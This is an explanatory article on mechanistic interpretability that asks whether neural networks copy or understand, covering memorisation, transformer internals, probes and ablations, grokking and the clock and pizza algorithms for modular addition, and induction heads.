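# Do neural networks copy or understand? What interpretability research has and has not shown

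## The question and the tools for looking inside a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights or parameters. An algorithm sets these weights during training. It starts from random values and adjusts them, example after example, to make the desired output a little more likely. A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. The largest models have billions or even trillions of weights, and anyone who has the file can read every one. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out that having all these numbers still does not explain how the model works.

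People disagree about whether a trained network repeats and recombines its training data or has learned how the things in the data behave and can generalise, which means performing correctly on inputs that were not in the training data. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that investigates this by examining and altering what happens inside trained networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace its roots to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks learn to spread a concept over several units. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what an image classifier had learned, and found that early layers responded to edges and deeper ones to more complex patterns. Work on language models followed, most of it since 2020.

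### What "copying" can mean

The word covers three different things. Suppose a model completes "The Golden Gate Bridge is in" with "San Francisco".

In the weakest sense of copying, the output matches a training text. Here it almost certainly does, but the match is poor evidence of how the network produced the output, because anyone who knows where the bridge is would write the same words.

In a second sense, the weights store a training text. This is called memorisation, and it means that the weights hold information about a particular training example beyond what general patterns in the data would provide. For example, a model that could recite page 40 of one particular guidebook, misprints included, would hold information that a general knowledge of San Francisco could not supply. Extraction means getting the model to output such an example, exactly or nearly so. A text may be stored in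 the weights even if no prompt tried so far has extracted it, which makes it hard to measure how much of a Harry Potter novel Llama 3.1 70B contains.

The third sense concerns the computation. A lookup table stores an answer for each input and retrieves it without computing anything further. An entry can simply link "Golden Gate Bridge" to "San Francisco", without storing any sentence that someone wrote. Lookup is also the sensible design for a fact like this, because you can't work out the city from the bridge's name.

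Other questions have answers that can be worked out, such as how old a bridge that opened in 1937 was in 2020. A lookup table would store the answer, 83. A general procedure would subtract the opening year from the later year, and would work for any building and any date. An intermediate possibility, often overlooked in arguments about copying, is a collection of heuristics, which are rules that each work on many inputs of one kind and fail outside them. One rule might be that anything opened in the 1930s was in its eighties in 2020, and another that the last digit of the age is ten minus the last digit of the opening year. Together they give 83, and they are right for every opening year from 1931 to 1939. For 1930 they give 80 instead of 90, but a tester who did not try that year would see what looked like flawless subtraction.

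A single network can do several of these things at once. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on random labels. The labels followed no rule, so the networks could only memorise them, and they did so perfectly. With true labels, the same kind of network generalised well to new pictures. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay on later research into this puzzle, suggests that a network tends to learn patterns shared by many examples first, because they get more frequent and more consistent updates during training than the quirks of any one example. The network may memorise the quirks too, often without doing any harm on other examples. Sometimes memorising them helps, because a network that stores the penguin as an exception doesn't have to change its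 rule about birds.

### Positions on understanding

Researchers also dispute whether any of this deserves the word "understanding". Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, something outside the text. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands talk through an undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps it. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in one islander's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

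A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave this position its slogan when they called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together based on how likely they are to occur together, with no access to what they mean. Neither argument predicts word-for-word repetition. Such a system can produce a sentence that nobody has written before, so a new sentence doesn't refute either argument. Finding a world model in a system trained only on text would be stronger evidence against them. A world model is an internal representation of the state of the thing described, which the system uses to produce its outputs.

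The argument for looking inside a network owes much to Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a computer that passes a conversation test by lookup. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, so programmers could in principle list every one in which one side's replies are sensible. The machine searches the list for a conversation that begins exactly as the present one has, and types out the next line. It would satisfy any judge, but Block argued that it had no more intelligence than a toaster. No real computer could hold such a list, so no real language model is this machine, but Block's conclusion does not depend on building it. If two systems can give the same answers and only one of them is intelligent, then intelligence depends on how the answers are produced.

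Knowing a network's training task does not reveal how the network works inside. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares calling a language model a pattern matcher with calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the river's shape. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make the same point and propose three tiers of understanding in place of a yes-or-no answer.

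In this scheme, a model has conceptual understanding of the Golden Gate Bridge if one internal feature responds to the bridge in all its forms, including a nickname, a sentence in another language or a photograph. A feature is a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers, or a single unit, that represents one recognisable property. State-of-the-world understanding requires the links between features to match the facts, such as the link between this bridge and its city. Its more demanding form requires the model to track a situation as it changes. Principled understanding requires the model to use a rule that generates facts instead of relying on a store of separate ones, as subtraction can give the age of any bridge in any year.

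Beckmann and Queloz concede that language models mostly work through many simple mechanisms running in parallel, a "bag of heuristics", whereas philosophers of science have long held that the deepest understanding relies on few principles. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need few principles because their working memory is small, a limit that networks don't share. Freeborn is more concerned about the lack of unity. For Freeborn, a system understands its subject to the degree that it has a compact internal model of real regularities and predicts new cases from it, so a pure memoriser understands nothing. Freeborn argues that deep networks often meet this standard, but in fragments that each work locally and do not combine into a few general principles. The disagreement is less about the facts than about how far a collection of rules that gives the right answers counts as understanding.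 Someone persuaded by Bender and Koller could accept all these findings and still object that a feature linking texts to other texts does not connect the model to an actual bridge.

### Why behaviour does not settle the question

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the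 hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

Claude had no finished proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions a 940-page manuscript by another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, but the manuscript takes a different approach and Masullo himself says it is far from ready. So language models do not only repeat their training texts. Aaronson (2026) made this point with an ironic headline, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and added a note for readers who took it literally.

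We can infer no more than that. The proof uses many published results, which Claude may well have memorised. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects that Alpöge, an exceptionally able mathematician, guided the work for months, which makes it hard to tell whose understanding of the problem the result shows. The checkers also examined only the proof, not Claude, and a correct proof could have come from general procedures, an enormous stock of heuristics, or a mixture of both.

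*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of the opposite kind. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to fill in a line of a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered no.

Mancoridis and colleagues start with why exams work on people. People tend to misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings, and the researchers call such a set a keystone. In their notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each possible example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation.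 A set of examples S is a keystone if any interpretation a person might hold that agrees with f* on S also agrees with it everywhere else. A model has "potemkin understanding" when it agrees with f* on all of S but disagrees with it on some other example. If models can go wrong in ways that people do not, a good exam result does not guarantee that a model understands the concept, even if it would for a student.

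To measure this, the study used a correct definition as the starting point and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When judging whether an example fit the concept, they had a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, or about 27 or 28 wrong answers in a hundred. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates may not apply to current ones. The gap between defining a concept and using it is what one would expect if the definitions came from stored text, because textbooks repeat definitions so often.

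A model can contain the right procedure and still give the wrong answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe work on syllogisms in which researchers found, inside a language model, a set of components that handled the logical form correctly. Other mechanisms, which responded to whether the statements sounded plausible, overrode these components. A model can also give right answers by the wrong means. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, and that a model can do well by recall on a test whose questions have leaked into its training data.

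### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Nearly all the language models in these disputes are transformers, a design from 2017. We can use the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in" as an example, treating each word as one token.

The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, which also encodes the token's position. At this stage the vector for "Bridge" does not depend on the surrounding words, so it is no different in a sentence about Brooklyn than in one about dentistry. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector at each position. If h is the vector before a layer, the vector afterwards is h + a + m, where a comes from the layer's attention part, computed from h, and m comes from its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), computed from h + a. (This leaves out some rescaling.) Researchers call the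 running vector the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every layer's contributions, and researchers can examine what each component added.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes three vectors from each position's stream: a query, a key and a value. At "Bridge", it multiplies the query with the key of each position up to that point and converts the results into weights that add up to one. If the head has learned queries and keys that match a noun with the words that qualify it, most of the weight falls on "Golden" and "Gate". The head then adds the weighted sum of the value vectors to the stream at "Bridge", which now carries information that distinguishes this bridge from others.

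The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger one, suppresses the entries below a threshold, and projects the rest back down to the original size. In Beckmann and Queloz's idealised picture, one unit of the larger vector becomes active only if "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" are both present. The weights leading out of that unit add directions representing "in San Francisco", "opened in 1937" and "designed by Joseph Strauss" to the stream. Real networks appear to fit more features than they have units by letting the directions overlap, so that one unit takes part in many unrelated features. Researchers use auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders to separate these features.

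In a later layer, a head copies the city from the position of "Bridge" to that of the last word, "in". The final step, the unembedding, turns the last vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and then into probabilities. "San" has the highest probability, so the model appends it to the prompt and runs again to get "Francisco".

A network's weights are numbers that stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights while processing a particular prompt. For example, the link between the bridge and the city is in the weights, but it appears in the activations only when the prompt mentions the bridge.

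### Probes, interventions and circuits

One way to check a story like this is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given property from the activations. Researchers would collect a few thousand sentences about landmarks, label each landmark as in San Francisco or elsewhere, and record the residual stream x at the landmark's name in one layer. A linear probe learns a direction w and an offset b such that w·x + b is positive for San Francisco and negative for other places. If the probe also succeeds on landmarks it did not train on, the city is readable at that point in the network.

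A probe trained to detect San Francisco may have learned to detect bridges instead, if most of its San Francisco examples were bridges and most of the others were museums. Better examples fix this, but not the deeper problem that information can be present in the activations without the model using it.

An intervention addresses this. Researchers change activations or weights and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. They might run the model on "The Brooklyn Bridge is in", record the activations at "Bridge", and insert them at the same position while the model processes the Golden Gate prompt. If the answer switches to New York, it depends on information carried at that position. Researchers can also remove a component's contribution, which is called ablation, or amplify a feature. When researchers at Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude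 3 Sonnet and asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the model named the bridge.

Interventions can also mislead. Quanta Magazine describes networks in which other components take over the work of a part that researchers have switched off, so a part may normally be in use even if switching it off has no effect. It also describes cases in which researchers had strong evidence that a concept was stored in one part of a model, but editing a different part changed the model's knowledge of it. Barez and colleagues accordingly rank a successful intervention well below an identified mechanism.

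A circuit is a set of connected components inside the network that are proposed to carry out one task together. In the bridge example, it would consist of the head that brings "Golden Gate" to "Bridge", the MLP that adds the city, the head that carries the city to the last word, and the connections between them. If the proposal is right, the model should still place landmarks correctly when researchers disable everything else, and should lose that ability but keep others when they disable only the circuit. Real circuits are larger. Kelly cites one in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that has 26 attention heads in seven functional groups. It identifies who receives something in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and Barez and colleagues warn that these methods may capture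 one contributing pathway and miss others.

The bridge circuit is a lookup, and it should be one. The same tools can distinguish a lookup from other mechanisms that could produce the bridge's age. Suppose researchers find where the model represents the opening year and change 1937 to 1930 there, without changing the prompt. A table keyed to the bridge's name will still give 83, while the two rules about decades and last digits will give 80 and subtraction will give 90. If several mechanisms run in parallel, as Beckmann and Queloz report they usually do, the probability may be divided among the three numbers.

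## Modular addition in a small transformer

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because 10 + 4 = 14, and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Mathematicians write this as 14 mod 12 = 2. With 113 in place of 12, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, few enough for a network to store in a lookup table, but a single rule also gives all the answers. Researchers can therefore leave some sums out of the training data and check whether the network still gets them right.

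In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition and then worked out how it computed its answers. Many later papers have used the same task, and some have corrected parts of the original account.

### Grokking

The network reads a, b and an equals sign, and scores each number from 0 to 112 as a possible answer. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the sums, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others, as a lookup table with no entries for them would. The researchers kept training it on the same sums, and after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

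Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this delayed jump in 2022 and called it grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. They read the jump as a sign of principled understanding, the highest tier in their scheme. The jump in accuracy can't establish this on its own, since a large enough collection of heuristics might also cover all the sums.

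### The algorithm

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed represents numbers as angles, like positions on a clock face with 113 marks. For a chosen whole number k, called a frequency, the number a sits k × a marks around the face, at an angle of 2πka/113. The network uses several such circles, each with its own k. In the network the researchers studied most closely, the frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

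For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which is 17 mod 113. On the circle with k = 14, the number 50 is 14 × 50 = 700 marks around, which is six full turns and 22 marks, or an angle of 70.1°. The number 80 is at mark 103, or 328.1°. The two angles add up to one full turn and 12 marks, and 17 is at mark 12 (38.2°).

The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, so it needs trigonometric identities to add them. Writing w for 2πk/113, these are:

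cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

In the example, the first line comes to 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. The network then compares the result with every candidate answer c, again using an identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others, but a single circle leaves some of them very close. With k = 14, the number 25 sits at mark 11, right next to 17, and scores 0.998. A slight inaccuracy anywhere in the network could tip the balance. With k = 35, however, 17 sits at mark 30 and 25 at mark 84, almost on the opposite side, so 25 scores −0.990. When the network adds the two scores, 25 has about 0.01 and 17 has 2. With all five frequencies, 17 has 5 and 25 has about 1.4. (The real network gives some circles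 a little more weight than others.)

Even this procedure includes some lookup, because the weights store each number's position on each circle. But this table has entries for 113 numbers instead of 12,769 sums, so it doesn't contain the answer to 50 + 80.

### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues found the circles with Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. The vectors for the numbers contained sizeable waves at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five. Most of the 512 units in the MLP also followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The researchers then measured the MLP's activations along the directions where cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) should appear if the account is right. These functions explained between 93% and 98% of the variation along those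 directions.

To check that the network was using these patterns, the researchers removed parts of its final scores and measured the change in loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%, so the rest had been slightly hurting performance. In another test, the researchers replaced the activations of 433 MLP units with values calculated from the formula, and accuracy did not change.

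Finally, they blocked the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines for the five frequencies from the MLP to the scores. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 numbers the same probability. This is unusually strong evidence for an explanation of a network, because they tested the network both without the proposed mechanism and with little besides it.

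### When the algorithm formed

Accuracy on the unseen sums rises abruptly, but the algorithm behind it forms gradually. Nanda and colleagues showed this by calculating two losses throughout training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the scores. For the excluded loss, they removed only those five and measured the loss on the training sums.

In the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss. The network was learning the training sums without using the key frequencies, which fits memorisation. From then until about epoch 9,400, the ordinary loss barely changed on training or unseen sums, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. This means the network was increasingly relying on the algorithm for sums it had already memorised. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and its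 accuracy on unseen sums jumped only then.

The likely cause is weight decay, which keeps pulling all weights towards zero during training. The algorithm works with smaller weights than storing thousands of answers requires, so weight decay favours it. Networks trained without weight decay or some similar pressure did not grok. With enough training sums, the delay disappeared, and the loss on training and unseen sums fell together. A network can therefore learn a general rule without a long period of memorisation first.

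Both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so researchers can calculate them only after training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found much of the algorithm at an even earlier stage, in a simpler network without attention that added numbers mod 97. When this network had just learned 99% of its training sums, it got none of the unseen ones right. Swaroop took the main frequency and the starting angles from each unit's weights and built a new network whose weights were perfectly regular waves with those frequencies and angles. This new network got 85% of the unseen sums right. A network built the same way from random weights got about 1% right, which is chance.

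Accuracy depended heavily on the tidying, though, and was considerably lower when Swaroop kept the uneven strengths that the waves had in the trained network. The result shows that while the network was memorising, it already contained most of the right frequencies and angles but could not yet use them. Swaroop also found that the waves in these weights are nearly square, switching between a high and a low value, whereas earlier studies had described smooth waves.

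None of this explains why training arrives at waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training does not have to find waves just because a network can add with them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers part of an answer for two-layer networks. Several frequencies compete within each unit, and the random starting values determine which one dominates.

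### The clock and the pizza

A few months after the original paper, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can add in a different way. They called the earlier algorithm the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". Their networks added numbers mod 59. A standard transformer appeared to use the clock, while one with its attention fixed at the same value for every position used the pizza.

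The pizza method also starts with numbers on a circle, but it averages their positions instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the point halfway between 2 and 4. Both pairs add up to 6. The pair 8 and 10 also adds up to 6 after wrapping around, but its midpoint lies in the direction of 9, opposite 3. Every pair that adds up to 6 has its midpoint on the line through 3 and 9, and each other answer has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer, or the right slice of the pizza, by finding the line nearest the midpoint.

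Averaging is easier for a network than multiplying sines and cosines, but it fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9, although the answers are 6 and 12. This weakness appears in the formula for the pizza's scores:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle, so the pizza gives weaker scores for those pairs. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. Using several circles compensated for these weaker scores, and the network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

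They also found networks that fitted neither description. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers, and around a tenth of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the details of those algorithms for later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. How often the circle appears may depend on how the networks are trained and how strictly researchers define a circle.

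Two later papers argue that the clock and the pizza are essentially the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 13.

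The number 113 is prime, so it does not split into smaller divisors like this. According to McCracken and colleagues, each circle instead narrows the answer to a group of candidates that lie close together on it, and the circles together leave only one. In the earlier example, k = 14 favours 17 and its neighbours on its circle, including 25, and k = 35 rules out 25. They predicted that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and confirmed this in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks.

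Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed clock network, the inputs to the MLP formed the same disc of averaged positions as in the pizza network. The researchers found this pattern across hundreds of trained networks and concluded that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

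If they are right, the 2023 account is wrong about the middle step, because attention averages the two positions instead of multiplying their sines and cosines. The account is still right that the network begins by placing numbers on circles of several frequencies and ends with scores that peak where a + b − c is zero.

### Many explanations of one network

The clock explanation had passed demanding tests before anyone described the pizza, which raises the question of whether such tests can ever single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough for them to check a vast number of possible explanations. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, including "x or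 y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x".

Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in this network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logical operations. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched each algorithm's steps. A match counted as perfect if changing the activations there always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even fully successful interventions did not identify a single explanation.

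The problem grew with the size of the network. With two units per layer, the median number of circuit-based explanations was 38, and with five it was 910,000. Training a network on several logical rules at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. The researchers note that several explanations may be acceptable if they all let people predict and control what the network does. But having several is a problem for anyone who wants to know which algorithm the network actually uses.

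XOR is an extreme case because it has only four combinations of inputs, all of which the network sees in training. An explanation of modular addition has to fit thousands of sums, which rules out far more explanations, though the dispute over the clock suggests that more than one can still fit. That dispute is only about how the network computes the sum. Every algorithm proposed so far computes it from the positions of the two numbers, and a lookup table of the training sums could not have answered the roughly 8,900 sums that were missing from it. For the question of copying, this matters more than whether the network uses the clock or the pizza. The finding does not extend to language models in general, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, discussed later, adds ordinary numbers differently.

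### Learning curves as evidence

Nanda's network started to form the algorithm thousands of epochs before epoch 10,000, but someone who saw only its accuracy during training would think the algorithm appeared suddenly around then. Learning curves are easy to misread in other ways too, as a recent dispute about language models shows.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, asked whether a model first learns how individual verbs behave and then generalises, or learns about whole classes of verbs from the start. Linguists have long debated the same question about children. The researchers used saved copies of GPT-2 small from throughout its training and looked at verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", and verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". Both kinds can come before "to the", but the next word is usually a recipient, such as "public" or "family", after a verb of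 giving and a place, such as "airport", after a verb of motion. At each stage, they measured how much the model's next-word predictions differed from verb to verb.

The two classes began to separate 50 training steps before verbs within the same class did. For two other classes, with verbs like "speak" and "spray", both separations began at the same time. A simple program that counted which words occurred with each verb showed the opposite order, with individual verbs separating first. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction.

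Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, applied the same kind of test to programs that can only memorise. Each program keeps a separate tally for every verb, so nothing it learns about "give" can affect "sell". In one of them, the estimated probability that a word follows a verb is

(count + s) / (n + 1000s)

where count is how often the word has followed that verb, n is the number of words recorded for the verb, and 1,000 is the size of the vocabulary. The number s sets how cautious the program is. If it has seen "walk" once, followed by "airport", then with s = 0.001 it gives "airport" a probability of about 50% the next time. With s = 1 it gives only 0.2%.

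When s was 0.1 or less, individual verbs separated first in at least 98% of runs. When s was 1, the classes separated first in 70% of runs and individual verbs in 17%. So a program with no knowledge of classes can still separate the classes first, which Jian and Manning took as a sign of abstraction. This is partly because of how the researchers define the two events. A difference between classes counts as soon as it is consistent, however small, but differences within a class have to reach a fixed size. A learner that changes its estimates slowly therefore tends to meet the first condition before the second.

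Houghton and Kapatsinski used invented word frequencies, and they do not claim that GPT-2 is a memoriser. Their result means that the order in which a network learns things cannot settle whether it is a memoriser. They also doubt that the question is well defined for a network, since part of learning how "give" behaves is learning what it has in common with "sell".

Sentences outside the training data provide a better test. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on an invented language whose sentences follow a fixed pattern of word categories. They calculated the probability a model would assign to each sentence if it had learned the grammar perfectly but memorised no particular sentence. A higher probability for a training sentence is a sign of memorisation.

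Early in training, the probabilities of training and unseen sentences rose together towards this level, so the models were learning the grammar. In the larger models, the probabilities of training sentences later rose above it, while those of unseen sentences fell back. These models generalised first and memorised afterwards, the reverse of grokking. This may be because every sentence in the invented language shows the same pattern of categories, whereas a network can store a few thousand modular sums more easily than it can find the rule for them.

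## Induction heads, a circuit whose job is copying

Induction heads are attention heads that copy text from earlier in the prompt. If a story mentions an unusual name twice, they help the model complete it the second time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Induction heads do copy, unlike the modular addition network, which learned to compute answers it could have copied from memory. But they follow a general rule that also works on text the model did not train on.

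### From tables to a rule

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers that had attention layers but no MLPs, so that they could work out the models' behaviour from the weights. They found that a model with one attention layer is a collection of lookup tables. Some entries link the current token to the next, such as "Barack" to "Obama". Other entries also depend on an earlier token. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the model raises the probability of "mind".

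Each head stores its table in a compressed form, which causes odd errors. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

Even these models did a lot of copying. In 10 of the 12 heads, attending to a token mostly made the model more likely to write that token again. But the heads did this only where the token was a plausible next word according to statistics from the training data, and there are no such statistics for an invented name.

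### How the circuit works

Models with two attention layers can handle invented names by combining one head from each layer. An example is the prompt "Blix Tarrow sneezed. Then Blix", with each word treated as one token.

The first head, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. The position of "Tarrow" now records that "Blix" came before it, and the position of "sneezed" records that "Tarrow" came before it.

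The induction head, in the later layer, uses this added information to build its keys, the vectors that queries are compared with. At the final "Blix", its query matches the key of any token that comes right after a "Blix". The only such token is "Tarrow", so the head attends to it and raises the score of "Tarrow" as the next token. After the model has written "Tarrow", the same steps favour "sneezed", which is why induction heads tend to repeat whole passages.

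The rule is often written as [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A and B can be any tokens. To check that it is this general, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to earlier copies of the token that came next. The weights also had the two properties that the explanation requires, matching identical tokens and making the model more likely to predict the token attended to.

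A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs. The circuit doesn't need to store an entry for any of these pairs, but it does need a stored representation of each token, much as the addition network needed a position on the circle for each number.

An induction head can be built another way, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of this in GPT-2. In this version, an earlier head finds the previous "Blix" and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position right after it.

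### What the evidence covers

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to predict later ones. They measured in-context learning in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters by comparing each model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th.

In models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before then, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was less than 0.15. Afterwards it was about 0.4, so the models typically gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

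The researchers also looked at how predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* changed during this period. The models got better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Induction, though a general rule for copying, is therefore a heuristic for predicting text.

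The timing alone is only a correlation. As Olsson and colleagues point out, this may be when layers first learn to work together, which could produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. They therefore changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at position j with the one before it:

new key = s × k(j) + (1 − s) × k(j − 1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. With this change, a head can find what came after "Blix" without relying on an earlier layer. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training than before.

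The strongest evidence came from ablation. Removing induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, ablation showed that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but was less conclusive about whether they account for most of it. The researchers did not ablate the larger models, so the claim about those rested on correlations and on their resemblance to small models.

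*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, filled part of this gap by testing models on artificial token sequences that they could learn only from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is causal evidence from larger models, but the task suits induction heads especially well.

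*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial theory of when the heads form. In the simplified transformer it analyses, the training time needed for the heads to form grows with the square of the context length.

### Learning a task from examples

"In-context learning" often refers to few-shot learning, which is more specific than a lower loss on later tokens. The prompt gives some examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and the model has to do the same task for a new word. Copying the token that came next earlier in the prompt would usually give the wrong answer.

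In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. To find function-vector heads, researchers record each head's average output on prompts whose examples demonstrate a task, such as giving a word's opposite. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and insert the recorded output. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

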